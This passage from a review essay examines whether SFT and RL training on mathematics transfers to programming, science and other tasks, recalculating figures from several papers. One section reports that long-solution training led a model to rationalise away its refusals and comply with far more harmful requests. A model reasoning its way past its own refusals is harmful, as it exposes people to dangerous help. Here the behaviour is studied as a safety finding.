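where n_g is the number of benchmarks in the group, and before_b and after_b are the scores of the original and the trained model on benchmark b. Huan and colleagues then divided by the gain in mathematics:

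$$\text{TI}_{\text{other}} = 100 \times \frac{\Delta R_{\text{other}}}{\Delta R_{\text{math}}}, \qquad \text{TI}_{\text{non}} = 100 \times \frac{\Delta R_{\text{non}}}{\Delta R_{\text{math}}}$$

A model that improved by 50% at mathematics and 10% at other reasoning would have an index of 20 for other reasoning. An index below zero means the model got worse at other reasoning while improving at mathematics.

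Huan and colleagues list index values for nine models trained by SFT and six trained by RL. On non-reasoning tasks, all nine SFT models have a negative index and five of the six RL models have a positive one. The abstract's claim that most of the models fail to transfer their gains holds for these tasks but not for other reasoning, where 14 of the 15 models have a positive index. The exception is the 7-billion-parameter version of s1.1.

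The RL models did not always do better than the SFT models on other reasoning, although the paper says they did so "consistently". The 7-billion-parameter SimpleRL model has an index of 10.0 for other reasoning, lower than eight of the nine SFT models. The SFT model LIMO and DAPO-Qwen-32B, an RL model of the same size, have nearly the same indices, with 16.8 and 15.8 for other reasoning and −6.7 and −6.8 for non-reasoning.

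The audit also compares models with different starting points. All six RL models began as base models, while seven of the nine SFT models began as instruction-trained ones. Further training can easily damage an instruction-trained model's ability to hold a conversation and follow requests, and a base model has much less of that ability to lose. Some of the apparent difference between SFT and RL could therefore come from the difference in starting models.

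### The same problems, taught two ways

Huan and colleagues dealt with this by training one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, in both ways on 47,000 mathematics problems. For RL, they used the group-based method of DeepSeek-R1, again with 16 attempts at each problem. For SFT, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the solutions, and they kept only those with correct answers. They trained one SFT model on solutions written in thinking mode, with long working, and another on solutions written without thinking.

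| Benchmark | Base model | SFT, thinking | SFT, no thinking | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mathematics* | | | | |
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 52.0 | 16.0 | 55.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 9.3 | 37.0 | 13.0 | 38.0 |
| MATH (500 problems) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 77.2 | 87.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 27.9 | 25.0 | 22.7 | 33.8 |
| *Other reasoning* | | | | |
| GPQA | 42.6 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
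| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 35.0 | 40.2 |
| *Non-reasoning* | | | | |
| CoQA (conversation) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO (time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 66.1 | 74.0 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (false statements) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |

The RL model improved on all 12 benchmarks, while each of the two SFT models got worse on seven. The RL model's averages rose from 27.7 to 53.8 in mathematics, from 30.2 to 51.0 in other reasoning and from 45.7 to 53.2 on non-reasoning tasks. (The paper reports 60.0 for the RL model's average in other reasoning, but its four scores average 51.0.) The SFT model with thinking averaged 49.8 in mathematics, 45.3 in other reasoning and 21.1 on non-reasoning tasks. Its mathematics average rose almost as much as the RL model's, but its non-reasoning average fell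 by more than half.

The SFT models probably still know how to do those tasks. HaluEval asks a model to tell factual statements from false ones, and random guessing between two possible answers would be right about half the time. A score of 2.3% therefore means that the marking program found hardly any usable answers. After training only on mathematical solutions, a model may well start a long derivation when the test requires a yes or a no. That is a real fault in an assistant, but training on a few hundred ordinary questions with short answers might fix it, whereas such training wouldn't restore lost knowledge.

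### One benchmark behind the index

The same problem can have the opposite effect, and here it inflates the Transferability Index. The base model scored 10.7% on ACPBench, a multiple-choice test of planning. That is worse than guessing, so it presumably failed to answer in the expected form most of the time. All three trained models scored between 65% and 70%. Because the index uses relative gains, a rise from 10.7% to 65.4% counts as 511%, while the RL model's useful gain of 10.9 points on LiveCodeBench counts as 37%.

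For the RL model, the relative gains in mathematics average 176%. The gains in other reasoning are 35%, 37%, 511% and 7%, with an average of 148%, so the index is 148/176, or about 84. Without ACPBench the average falls to 26% and the index to 15. The same calculation gives these values for all three models:

| Model | Index for other reasoning, as printed | Recalculated | Without ACPBench |
|---|---|---|---|
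| RL | 79.6 | 83.9 | 15.0 |
| SFT, thinking | 68.6 | 85.7 | −0.5 |
| SFT, no thinking | 741.5 | 741.5 | −24.9 |

Two of the printed index values don't follow from the printed scores. The 68.6 for the SFT model with thinking is identical to its ACPBench score, so it may be a copying error. With the correct values, the SFT model with thinking has a slightly higher index than the RL model unless ACPBench is excluded. This is the opposite of the paper's conclusion.

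The model without thinking has by far the highest index because it barely improved at mathematics. The index divides by the average relative gain in mathematics, which was only 18% for this model, so its jump on ACPBench produces an index of 741. The small divisor also exaggerates its index of −250 for non-reasoning tasks, on which it lost fewer points than the SFT model with thinking, whose index is −41. The index would be undefined for a model that gained nothing in mathematics, and if a model got slightly worse, every improvement elsewhere would count as negative transfer.

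Plain percentage points are easier to interpret than the index. Leaving out ACPBench, the RL model gained an average of 9.5 points in other reasoning, while the SFT model with thinking gained 0.9 and the one without thinking lost 0.9. RL's advantage in this experiment is real and clearer than it looks from the index, but the transfer is far smaller than one would expect from an index value of 84. The advantage also comes mainly from programming. On GPQA, the RL model gained 15.1 points and the SFT model with thinking gained a similar 13.3.

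CoQA has a similar influence on the non-reasoning index. The base model scored 10.0% on CoQA, and excluding it lowers the RL model's index from 29 to about 5. Excluding it hardly changes the losses of the SFT model with thinking.

None of these benchmarks is a plain symbolic task. The nearest is ACPBench, whose questions are about actions and their consequences in simple planning problems, but its scores are the hardest to interpret. The experiment gives good evidence that RL on mathematics can help with programming and science questions without making a model worse at other tasks, but almost no evidence about long addition or unfamiliar algorithms.

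### Changes inside the models

Huan and colleagues also measured how far training had shifted each model's hidden states, the long lists of numbers that its layers produce as it processes a text. They reduced the hidden states to two numbers per layer using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the data vary most. They then averaged these numbers over the questions and layers to get one central point for the original model and another for the trained one. They took the distance between the two points as the shift.

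Their other measure was the KL divergence between the two models' probabilities for the next token. If p is the trained model's distribution and q the original's, it is

$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x) \log \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

Suppose the original model continues with "So" 90% of the time and "Wait" 10% of the time. If training changes these to 80% and 20%, the divergence is about 0.04. If it changes them to 50% and 50%, the divergence is about 0.51.

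RL changed the model less than SFT did on both measures. In mathematics, the RL model's hidden states shifted by 8.5, compared with 19.2 for SFT with thinking and 21.4 for SFT without. On IFEval, the output divergence was 0.019 for the RL model and 0.283 for the SFT model without thinking. When asked to write a resignation email, the SFT model used 158 words or fragments that the original model would have ranked differently, including a series of "Wait"s, while the RL model used 14. These counts partly reflect length, since longer responses have more chances to differ.

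The difference follows fairly directly from how the two methods work. RL reinforces text that the model wrote itself, so every token it makes more likely was already fairly likely. SFT on another model's solutions raises the probability of tokens that the original model might almost never have chosen. The SFT runs also used a learning rate fifty times higher than the RL run did. The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment, so the size of the shift can't be attributed to the type of training alone.

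Huan and colleagues attribute the lost abilities to the larger shifts in hidden states, but the measurements fit this explanation only loosely. On non-reasoning tasks, the hidden states shifted by 36.9 under RL and 38.2 under SFT with thinking, yet the RL model's scores rose by 7.6 points and the SFT model's fell by 24.5. In the wider audit, LIMO and the 32-billion-parameter s1.1 model had the same shift on non-reasoning tasks, but their indices on those tasks were −6.7 and −36.8.

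A distance doesn't show whether a change is helpful or harmful, and two numbers per layer leave out most of what a hidden state contains. A large change in output may also be only a change in style. To establish that the shift caused the losses, researchers would need to intervene, for instance by restoring the original activity in some layers during a conversation and checking whether the scores recover.

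### "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes"

The slogan that many people attach to these results comes from the title of an earlier paper, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), which did not study transfer from mathematics to other subjects. Chu, Zhai and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, which accepts text and images, on a navigation task, V-IRL, and a card game, GeneralPoints, in which a player combines the values of four cards to reach a target number. They then tested it on versions of the same tasks with changed rules or appearance, for example with different values for the face cards. RL improved performance on the changed versions, whereas SFT made it worse.

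This is a good test of whether a model has learned a rule or a set of answers, but it gives little evidence about whether practice at the card game would help with anything else. The slogan also leaves out that Chu and colleagues used SFT before RL so that the model would produce answers in a format the automatic checker could read.

The 2026 conference version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* still finds that RL transfers better than SFT, but attributes this to on-policy training, which uses text the model itself has just written. According to its abstract, on-policy training helps with either rewards or supervised learning. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about training models to solve mathematics problems more briefly, but bases it on a comparison that uses only mathematics problems.

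Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* that the usual comparison of RL and SFT gives SFT much less data. In their experiments on Qwen2.5-7B, RL made eight attempts at each mathematics problem, while SFT got one correct solution. With this setup, RL raised the average on 12 general benchmarks from 33.8 to 43.8, and SFT did worse. When the researchers gave SFT as many correct solutions as RL had found, about 39,000, SFT almost matched RL. When they also added about 98,000 incorrect attempts to match RL's total, SFT did about as well as RL.

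It is odd that wrong solutions help if SFT works by teaching correct reasoning, but Hou and colleagues suggest that failed attempts still contain correct steps. Some of their results again suggest that answer format affects scores. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, the base model scored 9.2%, the RL model 45.7% and a model fine-tuned on Qwen3-14B's solutions 1.1%, far below what guessing would score. On ACPBench, by contrast, a model fine-tuned on the RL model's own solutions beat the RL model by 7.9 points.

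Their best SFT model did better than RL, but 90% of its data came from a model that had already been through RL. SFT can evidently pass on what RL produces, but this doesn't show that SFT could have achieved the same result alone. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, tested whether it could by fine-tuning Qwen3-4B-Base on its own correct answers, without using an RL model.

Chaudhry's task is close to a plain symbolic one. A problem might be to take the whole numbers from 10 to 50, keep the multiples of 3, double them and count how many exceed 60 (the answer is 6). RL and SFT used the same 100 problems and the same number of sampled answers, 19,200. RL beat SFT by 8.4 points on easy problems and by 9.2 on mixed ones. In a third comparison, on problems that the base model sometimes solved, RL scored 77.8%. SFT on the model's own correct answers scored 66.9%, no better than the untrained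 model's 67.3%. Repeating SFT three times, with fresh answers from the improved model each time, closed about 30% of the gap with RL.

This contradicts the strongest form of the on-policy explanation, in which a model's own text is all that matters. RL also learned from failures and drew new answers at each of its 300 steps. But the experiment used only one small model and trained it on the task itself. Chaudhry set longer problems with wider ranges, which would have tested length generalisation, but the RL models ran out of tokens on 20% to 55% of them, too many to draw a conclusion.

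RL is not always better than SFT. *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), a study of models that reason about images, found that SFT on 2,000 examples matched RL on 20,000 and transferred better to text-only problems. Hu et al. (2026), in *Breaking Barriers*, found that RL's gains can vanish in fields that need a different pattern of reasoning. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* argues that some comparisons may have stopped SFT too early.

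### Skill by skill

An average over benchmarks can hide that a model has become better at one part of reasoning and worse at another. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (Bai, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tries to separate the parts with a test of five skills: calculation, enumeration (listing every case), simulation (following a process step by step), recalling facts and diagnosis (finding a mistake in a given solution). One calculation problem asks for the second-largest prime factor of 49,766, which is 149. In a simulation problem, the numbers from 1 to 120 are on a board, and every minute a rule replaces each number with another.

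They tested Qwen3-14B-Base, versions of it trained with SFT or RL following the set-up of Huan and colleagues, and two smaller Qwen3 models. The RL models had fairly even profiles across the five skills. The SFT models tended to improve sharply in one skill, often diagnosis or calculation, but fall below the original model in others, such as simulation and enumeration.

This is the most worrying result about SFT for symbolic competence. A model needs simulation and enumeration to run an unfamiliar algorithm or keep count through a long string, and it could lose them while its mathematics scores rose. The diagnosis scores deserve less weight, because a model had to check itself explicitly to be counted as correct, with phrases such as "wait" or "let's recheck", and these are common in long worked solutions.

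Bai and colleagues also report that SFT and RL changed a similar proportion of the models' parameters, so RL didn't preserve skills merely by changing fewer parameters. They attribute the difference in how well skills were preserved to the training objective, but their SFT models learned from another model's text, so the source of the text could explain it equally well. Little transferred from mathematics to non-reasoning tasks with either method, though the RL models kept a more balanced set of skills on those tasks.

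## Does learning from worked solutions transfer if training lasts longer?

Learning from worked solutions can transfer with longer training if the solutions are long and the model is capable enough to learn from them. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics. Its programming and science scores fell at first, then rose well above where they started as training continued. In *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning*, Hassid, Adi and Schwartz (2026) trained models on far more mathematics and found that none of it carried over to programming. The two studies share a base model, so the choice of base model can't explain the disagreement.

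### From one epoch to eight

Ren and colleagues had Qwen3-32B write long solutions to 20,480 mathematics problems and kept one solution with the right answer for each. They first trained Qwen3-14B-Base on these solutions for one epoch, a single pass through the data. Huan and colleagues had found that SFT did much worse than RL on the same model, and the result here was similar. The MATH score rose by 12.7 points, but LiveCodeBench rose by only 4.7 and GPQA by 2.8, and IFEval, which tests instruction following, fell by 9.9.

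They then trained the model for eight epochs (640 parameter updates) and tested it along the way. The scores below are percentages, averaged over three runs.

| Updates | MATH (500 problems) | LiveCodeBench | GPQA | IFEval | Tokens per GPQA answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.8 | 37.5 | 41.8 | 64.2 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 68.2 | 15.5 | 29.3 | 35.6 | 23,300 |
| 80 (one epoch) | 90.6 | 42.0 | 46.1 | 58.2 | 17,000 |
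| 320 | 94.9 | 53.3 | 60.0 | 65.9 | 10,000 |
| 640 (eight epochs) | 95.3 | 54.5 | 63.4 | 68.4 | 9,000 |

A quarter of the way through the first epoch, the model had lost more than half of its LiveCodeBench score. By the end it had gained 17 points. In the single run that Ren and colleagues use for most of their comparisons, LiveCodeBench rose from 37.5% to 55.1% and GPQA from 44.1% to 63.3%. (In their other tables the base model's GPQA score is 41.8%, which would make the gain slightly larger.)

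Longer answers probably explain much of the dip. After 20 updates, the average GPQA answer was 23 times as long as before, and the test cut answers off at 32,768 tokens, so many must have ended without a conclusion. The model learned to produce long reasoning before it learned to finish it. On one geometry problem, the model at update 40 derived an equation it couldn't solve, wrote several times that it was stuck, and ran out of tokens. At update 640, it made an arithmetic slip on the same problem, solved it a second way, and corrected the slip after finding that the two results disagreed.

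Ren and colleagues also counted phrases that signal reconsideration, such as "wait" and "let me recheck". In wrong GPQA answers, these rose from fewer than one per thousand tokens in the base model to 26 at update 40, then fell to 10 by the end of training. Correct answers at update 40 contained 15 per thousand tokens. The fully trained model therefore uses these phrases less often than the model at update 40, and more of its answers are correct.

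Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found the same benefit from repetition in other models. They trained Olmo3-7B on long solutions covering mathematics, code and general conversation, and tested it on GPQA and two years of AIME. It averaged 17% after one pass over 51,200 examples and 39% after 32 passes over 1,600 of them, with the same number of updates. But the models trained for one pass finished only 24% of their answers, compared with 89% after 32 passes, and unfinished answers score nothing.

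When Kopiczko and colleagues trained Olmo3-7B on correct mathematics solutions alone, its score on GPQA, a science benchmark, was 3.0% after one epoch and 23.4% after 16. The higher score is still no better than guessing, so the extra epochs may have taught the model only to finish its answers. Learning to finish could also explain the recovery in Ren and colleagues' runs, but not all of the later gain, because their base model already gave short answers and scored well above chance.

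The benefit of repetition also fits poorly with the slogan "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes". Ren and colleagues found that eight passes over 2,500 examples led to higher scores than one pass over 20,000, by 13.1 points on GPQA and 6.3 on LiveCodeBench, with the same number of updates. Kopiczko and colleagues found that scores stopped improving at about the point where a model could predict nearly every token of its training solutions. Memorising the solutions therefore coincided with doing better on new problems, which they leave unexplained as an open problem. The benefit also has limits, since their Qwen3-4B averaged 29.1% after eight epochs but 12.4% after 128.

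Some earlier evidence against SFT may come from models tested during the dip. For instance, Bai and colleagues saw losses in simulation and enumeration that might shrink with more training, but Ren and colleagues didn't measure those skills.

In Ren and colleagues' comparison, SFT beat RL on all five mathematics and reasoning benchmarks. This doesn't show that SFT beats RL in general, because their RL model scored only 19.7% on AIME 2024, and Huan and colleagues had reached 55.7% with RL on the same base model.

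### Too much training, and too small a model

To find out when longer training becomes harmful, Ren and colleagues doubled the number of epochs to 16. With a learning rate that gradually fell to zero, the model kept its gains, ending at 58.0% on LiveCodeBench and 63.3% on GPQA. When they doubled the peak rate and held it constant, the scores rose and then fell sharply. The LiveCodeBench score peaked at 51.3% and ended at 30.9%, below the base model's. The score on AIME 2024, a mathematics test, fell from 56.7% to 37.0%, and the answers grew longer again.

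The size of the model mattered as well. The next table gives scores before and after the standard eight epochs.

| Qwen3 base model | LiveCodeBench | GPQA | Tokens per LiveCodeBench answer, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 9.1 → 7.0 | 14.3 → 9.4 | 28,900 |
| 4 billion | 20.6 → 24.4 | 14.6 → 37.9 | 22,200 |
| 8 billion | 29.1 → 31.0 | 37.5 → 48.5 | 17,200 |
| 14 billion | 37.5 → 55.1 | 41.8 → 63.3 | 12,500 |

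The smallest model never got past the long-winded phase. On one number problem, it wrote "Let me check 17, 53, 71" dozens of times until it reached its token limit. Ren and colleagues conclude that weak models copy the style of careful reasoning without learning to reason carefully.

The 4-billion-parameter model's 23-point gain on GPQA is less impressive than it looks because the model started below chance, and training on either of two other datasets, one without any long reasoning, also raised its score to about 38%. Apparently, almost any clean set of solutions would have taught the model to give a usable answer.

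The choice of teacher could matter as much as the size of the model being trained. The 8-billion-parameter model gained 13.0 points on LiveCodeBench when trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, but only 1.9 when trained on Qwen3-32B's. Training on a single set of solutions can therefore give a misleading picture of what a model of a given size can transfer.

### Four kinds of solution

If training on mathematics improves programming, the cause might be the mathematics or it might be the way the solutions go about it. Ren and colleagues tried to separate these by training on four datasets of about 20,000 examples each. One was the set of long solutions. Another contained the same solutions with the thinking cut out, leaving only the tidy write-up at the end. The third had short, human-written solutions to the same problems, from the NuminaMath collection. The fourth contained no mathematics problems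 in the usual sense, only a number game called Countdown. These are the results for Qwen3-14B-Base:

| Training data | MATH | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA | MMLU-Pro | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8 | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 61.8 | 64.2 |
| Long solutions | 95.1 | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 74.4 | 68.9 |
| Write-ups only | 82.4 | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 69.1 | 71.7 |
| Human-written | 74.8 | 14.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 59.0 | 52.8 |
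| Countdown | 91.5 | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 65.4 | 61.3 |

Training on the write-ups produced small gains everywhere, and including the thinking added another 15 points on both LiveCodeBench and GPQA. Training on the human-written solutions made the model worse, which Ren and colleagues attribute to the solutions' poor quality, since many skip steps. Their unfamiliar style could also have contributed. The write-ups came from a model in the same family as the student, so they were probably closer in style to what the student would have written.

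In Countdown, the player gets three or four numbers and has to combine them into a target using ordinary arithmetic. If the numbers are 3, 5, 8 and 20 and the target is 53, a player might start with 20 × 3 = 60 and subtract 8 to get 52, but adding or subtracting the remaining 5 gives 57 or 47. The player could then go back and try 20 − 5 = 15, multiply by 3 to get 45, and add 8 to get 53. The game requires a player to try something, see that it fails, return to an earlier point and check the final answer, but it requires no algebra, geometry or scientific knowledge.

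After 20,000 such games, the model gained 8.9 points on GPQA and 6.3 on LiveCodeBench. Ren and colleagues infer that procedures such as backtracking and verification can carry over even when the content doesn't. This is some of the best evidence for shared procedures, because facts about Countdown seem unlikely to help with a chemistry question.

The comparison with the write-ups better shows the size of the effect. Countdown scored 24.7 points higher than the write-ups on AIME, but only 4.7 higher on GPQA and 3.5 higher on LiveCodeBench, and it scored 3.7 lower on MMLU-Pro. Most of the advantage was in mathematics. The three repeated runs covered only the long solutions, so it is unknown how much the Countdown scores would vary between runs.

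Another result in the paper is stronger evidence that mathematical content isn't what helps. Ren and colleagues also trained the model on 20,480 long solutions to programming problems, without a set of mathematics problems. Its AIME score rose from 14.7% to 60.3%, not far below the 66.0% from training on mathematics, and its GPQA score reached 62.5%. The gains seem to come from long solutions to varied, difficult problems, and mathematics is one source of them.

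It is less certain that backtracking is the useful ingredient. After Countdown training, the model's GPQA answers were about four times as long as the base model's, so it may have benefited simply from writing more before it answered. A control would be to train on long Countdown solutions with the same wording but shuffled steps. Qwen3 may also have already seen a good deal of long reasoning in pre-training, so that any examples of it, even from a toy game, were enough to make the model use it. InternLM2.5-20B, an older model from another developer, gained less than one point on MATH from Countdown training. Ren and colleagues attribute this to its weaker starting ability, but a difference in pre-training data would produce the same result.

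More backtracking is not always better, either. In *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, Li, Xi and colleagues (2026) had two teacher models solve the same set of about 500,000 mathematics problems. DeepSeek-R1 often branched into new ideas without following any of them far, whereas OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b tended to pursue one line of deduction. All four student models did better after learning from gpt-oss-120b than from R1, by 4.8 to 21.0 points on average, and longer training didn't close the gap. Removing the R1 solutions with the most frequent branching improved results by 3.6 points on average. All the tests were in mathematics, so they don't show which style transfers better to other subjects.

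The best amount of backtracking in worked solutions seems to depend on the task. According to *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (2025), models did best at Countdown after training on solutions with one backtrack, and best at Sudoku after training on solutions with many more. On Arc-1D, another puzzle, they did best with none.

*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) uses a design that could identify which procedure matters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 1,200 Countdown games in five ways: with backtracking alone, with backtracking plus one of three other habits (checking answers, setting subgoals, or working backward from the target), and with all four. Training Qwen3-14B-Base separately on each set of solutions and testing it on GPQA and LiveCodeBench would directly test Ren and colleagues' explanation.

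### What else carries over

Training on the long solutions also made the models less safe. Ren and colleagues gave the models 300 harmful requests from a test called HEx-PHI and had GPT-4.1 judge the replies. Qwen3-14B-Base fully complied with 20.0% of the requests before this training, 23.3% after training on the write-ups, and 53.7% after training on the long solutions, although nothing in either dataset was about harmful requests.

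The base model often refused in one sentence. The trained model would begin with a warning, give reasons in its thinking why the request was acceptable (for "educational purposes", say), and then answer. A phrase-matching program found this kind of justification in 6.3% of the base model's replies, 31.0% after training on the write-ups and 67.3% after training on the long solutions.

Ren and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to keep looking for a way around obstacles, and treated its own refusal as one more obstacle. The evidence favours this over the simpler explanation that training made the model more helpful in general, because the model trained on write-ups scored higher for helpfulness in ordinary conversation but complied with far fewer harmful requests. If they are right, the same persistence helps the model solve programming problems and get past its own refusals. A developer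 would normally add safety training after this stage, and the experiment doesn't show how well that would work.

### Mathematics from random weights

Hassid and colleagues are much more pessimistic about this kind of training. They argue that it fits a model to a particular distribution, meaning a particular kind of problem and answer. They compare this to how developers fine-tuned BERT, an early Google language model, separately for each task. On this view, a model becomes good at whatever its developers train it on and needs more training for anything new.

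Their test was to leave out pre-training. If fine-tuning were pure elicitation, a model with random parameters should learn next to nothing from it. They took the Qwen2.5 architecture at four sizes and trained each on about 100 billion tokens of long solutions, either to mathematics problems or to programming problems. For comparison, they gave the same training to the ordinary Qwen2.5 base models, and to models with a brief pre-training on 10 billion tokens of general text. At 14 billion parameters, these were the scores on the subject that each model had trained on:

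| Starting point | MATH | Four mathematics contests | LiveCodeBench (V5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random parameters | 79.2 | 29.0 | 51.0 |
| Brief pre-training | 88.0 | 42.2 | 53.9 |
| Full pre-training | 92.5 | 44.8 | 60.3 |

A model trained only on mathematics solutions got 79.2% on MATH. One of the AIME problems it solved was to find every base b above 9 in which 17 divides 97. The model wrote the two numbers as b + 7 and 9b + 7, found that dividing the second by the first left a remainder of −56, and concluded that b + 7 must divide 56. This gave b = 21 and b = 49, and it then checked both. So a model can pick up the habit of checking its work, and the English it needs to do so, from mathematics solutions alone.

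This is good evidence that a high score on MATH doesn't require broad knowledge. It is weaker evidence about what fine-tuning does to a pre-trained model, because a model can learn a lot from a hundred billion tokens alone. The models that started with random parameters performed poorly for the first few thousand updates, at about 2 million tokens each. Ren and colleagues trained on at most 2.7 billion tokens in total (20,480 solutions of up to 16,384 tokens, eight times over), or about 1,300 of those updates. A model starting with random parameters would still have been weak at that point, so the gains in Ren and colleagues' models must have relied heavily on what those models had learned in pre-training.

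### The zeros in the cross-domain table

Hassid and colleagues also tested their mathematics models on programming and their programming models on mathematics. Nearly every score was 0.0%. The highest was 0.4%, which a fully pre-trained model with 3 billion parameters got on a set of LiveCodeBench problems. At 14 billion parameters, the fully pre-trained mathematics model got 0.0% on both sets of programming problems, and the fully pre-trained programming model got 0.1% on MATH.

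For the models that started from random parameters, these zeros are weak evidence of poor reasoning, because a model trained only on mathematics solutions has had almost no chance to learn Python. A fairer test would use tasks that need no new language, such as long sums, Countdown or an invented operation like ⊕. These models would be ideal for such tests because they were trained only on mathematics, so any success would have to come from that training.

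The zeros of the fully pre-trained models need a different explanation, because the same models did better before the training. The 14-billion-parameter base model scored 5.8% on the programming problems and 13.6% on MATH under strict rules, which accept a mathematics answer only inside a box command and a program only inside a marked block of Python. Under relaxed rules, which search the whole reply for an answer, its MATH score was 56.5%.

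Answer format could therefore account for a good part of the failure. After 100 billion tokens of mathematics, a model may well end every reply with a boxed value, even when the prompt asks for a program. A programming model may answer a school algebra question with Python, which the strict rules would mark wrong even if the program was correct. A model that could once solve more than half of MATH scored 0.1%, which looks more like a failure to give usable answers than an inability to do algebra. But Hassid and colleagues report relaxed scores only for the base models, so this explanation is unconfirmed. Relaxed rules also raised the base model's programming score only from 5.8% to 8.8%, so they may not raise the mathematics models' scores much either.

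### Why the studies disagree

Ren and colleagues repeated their experiment on Qwen2.5-14B-Base, which makes a close comparison possible.

| | Ren and colleagues | Hassid and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-14B |
| Author of the solutions | Qwen3-32B | DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ |
| Training tokens | At most 2.7 billion | About 100 billion |
| Updates | 640 | 50,000 |
| Peak learning rate | 0.00005 | 0.0003 |
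| MATH before training | 65.7 | 13.6 strict, 56.5 relaxed |
| LiveCodeBench, before → after | 17.6 → 45.1 | 5.8 → 0.0 |

The base model can't explain the difference, since it is the same. The result also weakens the idea that transfer depends on reasoning traces in the pre-training data. Qwen2.5 dates from 2024, before long traces from reasoning models were widely available, so it probably saw few of them, yet it still gained 27.5 points on LiveCodeBench. The idea could still hold for Countdown, which Ren and colleagues didn't try with Qwen2.5. The source of the solutions is also unlikely to be the reason, because DeepSeek-R1's solutions transferred well in Ren and colleagues' own runs.

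Scoring clearly affects the results, since the two teams gave the same untrained model the same 500 MATH problems and got 65.7% and 13.6%. They also used different selections of LiveCodeBench problems, which could explain part of the gap before training but not a fall to zero. Ren and colleagues' prompt also asked for code in a marked block, and their mathematics-trained models evidently complied often enough to score 45.1%. So some models trained on mathematics can still follow a strict format, but one with about 40 times as much of that training may not.

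The amount of training and the learning rate could also have destroyed the programming skill itself. When Ren and colleagues held the rate at 0.0001 for 1,280 updates, the model's LiveCodeBench score fell below the base model's. Hassid and colleagues used a peak rate three times as high and made 39 times as many updates. Their rate fell over time and their dataset was much larger, so the model would have been less likely to overfit to particular solutions. But more varied mathematics would not necessarily preserve programming skill if the training never exercised it.

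The easiest check would be to rescore the replies that Hassid and colleagues already have under the relaxed rules. If the mathematics models then scored around 45% on programming, the dispute would be about format. If they still scored near zero, someone should train Qwen2.5-14B-Base on one large set of mathematics solutions, at both learning rates, and test it on programming after 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 billion tokens. At each point, they could also train a copy on a few hundred easy programming examples to restore the format. If the copies' scores rose at first and then fell with more training, both studies would be right about the training lengths they covered.

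## Does reinforcement learning on mathematics help with unfamiliar puzzles and algorithms?

Reinforcement learning on mathematics helps a little with unfamiliar puzzles and algorithms, but training on the puzzles themselves helps far more. Transfer in the opposite direction is much stronger. Models trained on logic puzzles, or even on ordinary chat, can improve at mathematics almost as much as models trained on mathematics.

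### Four subjects, one model

In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the group-based method of DeepSeek-R1 to train four copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, each on 5,000 problems from one domain: mathematics, multiple-choice science, logic or puzzles. The puzzle set covered 36 kinds of task, while the logic set contained only knights-and-knaves problems.

In a knights-and-knaves puzzle, every islander is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. Suppose A says "B is a knave" and B says "We are both knights". If B were a knight, A would be one too, but then A's statement would be false, which is impossible for a knight. So B is a knave, and A, who said so, is a knight. A puzzle with n islanders has 2ⁿ possible answers, so random guessing rarely works when n is large.

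The table shows scores in per cent at the first and last steps of training.

| Trained on | MATH (500 problems) | GPQA | Knights and knaves | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 40.6 → 66.3 | 10.7 → 19.6 | 21.3 → 30.3 | 2.1 → 5.9 |
| Science | 41.8 → 62.6 | 9.6 → 36.9 | 22.3 → 25.9 | 1.5 → 3.9 |
| Logic | 36.4 → 60.6 | 8.1 → 21.5 | 21.1 → 97.7 | 2.8 → 6.2 |
| Puzzles | 40.2 → 58.4 | 10.7 → 29.2 | 20.1 → 32.9 | 2.3 → 29.0 |

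Mathematics training raised the logic score by 9.0 points, about 12% of the gain that logic training produced. Logic training raised the MATH score by 24.2 points, or 94% of the gain that mathematics training produced. The exact percentages are uncertain because the starting scores on MATH differ by up to 5.4 points, even though all four copies began as the same model.

The GPQA results are weak evidence about scientific ability. Guessing would score 25%, so the mathematics model's rise from 10.7% to 19.6% probably means only that it gave a valid option more often. Only the copies trained on science or on puzzles ended above 25%.

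The paper's later tables give different final scores for single-domain training. Mathematics training reaches 82.8% on MATH instead of 66.3%, logic training 88.1% on knights and knaves instead of 97.7%, and puzzle training 20.2% on puzzles instead of 29.0%. The earlier scores come from logs kept during training, so a separate test with other settings may explain the difference, but the paper doesn't discuss it. The two MATH scores differ by 16.5 points, nearly as much as the model gained from puzzle training, so scores from different tables in this paper are not comparable.

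### Transfer between generated exercises

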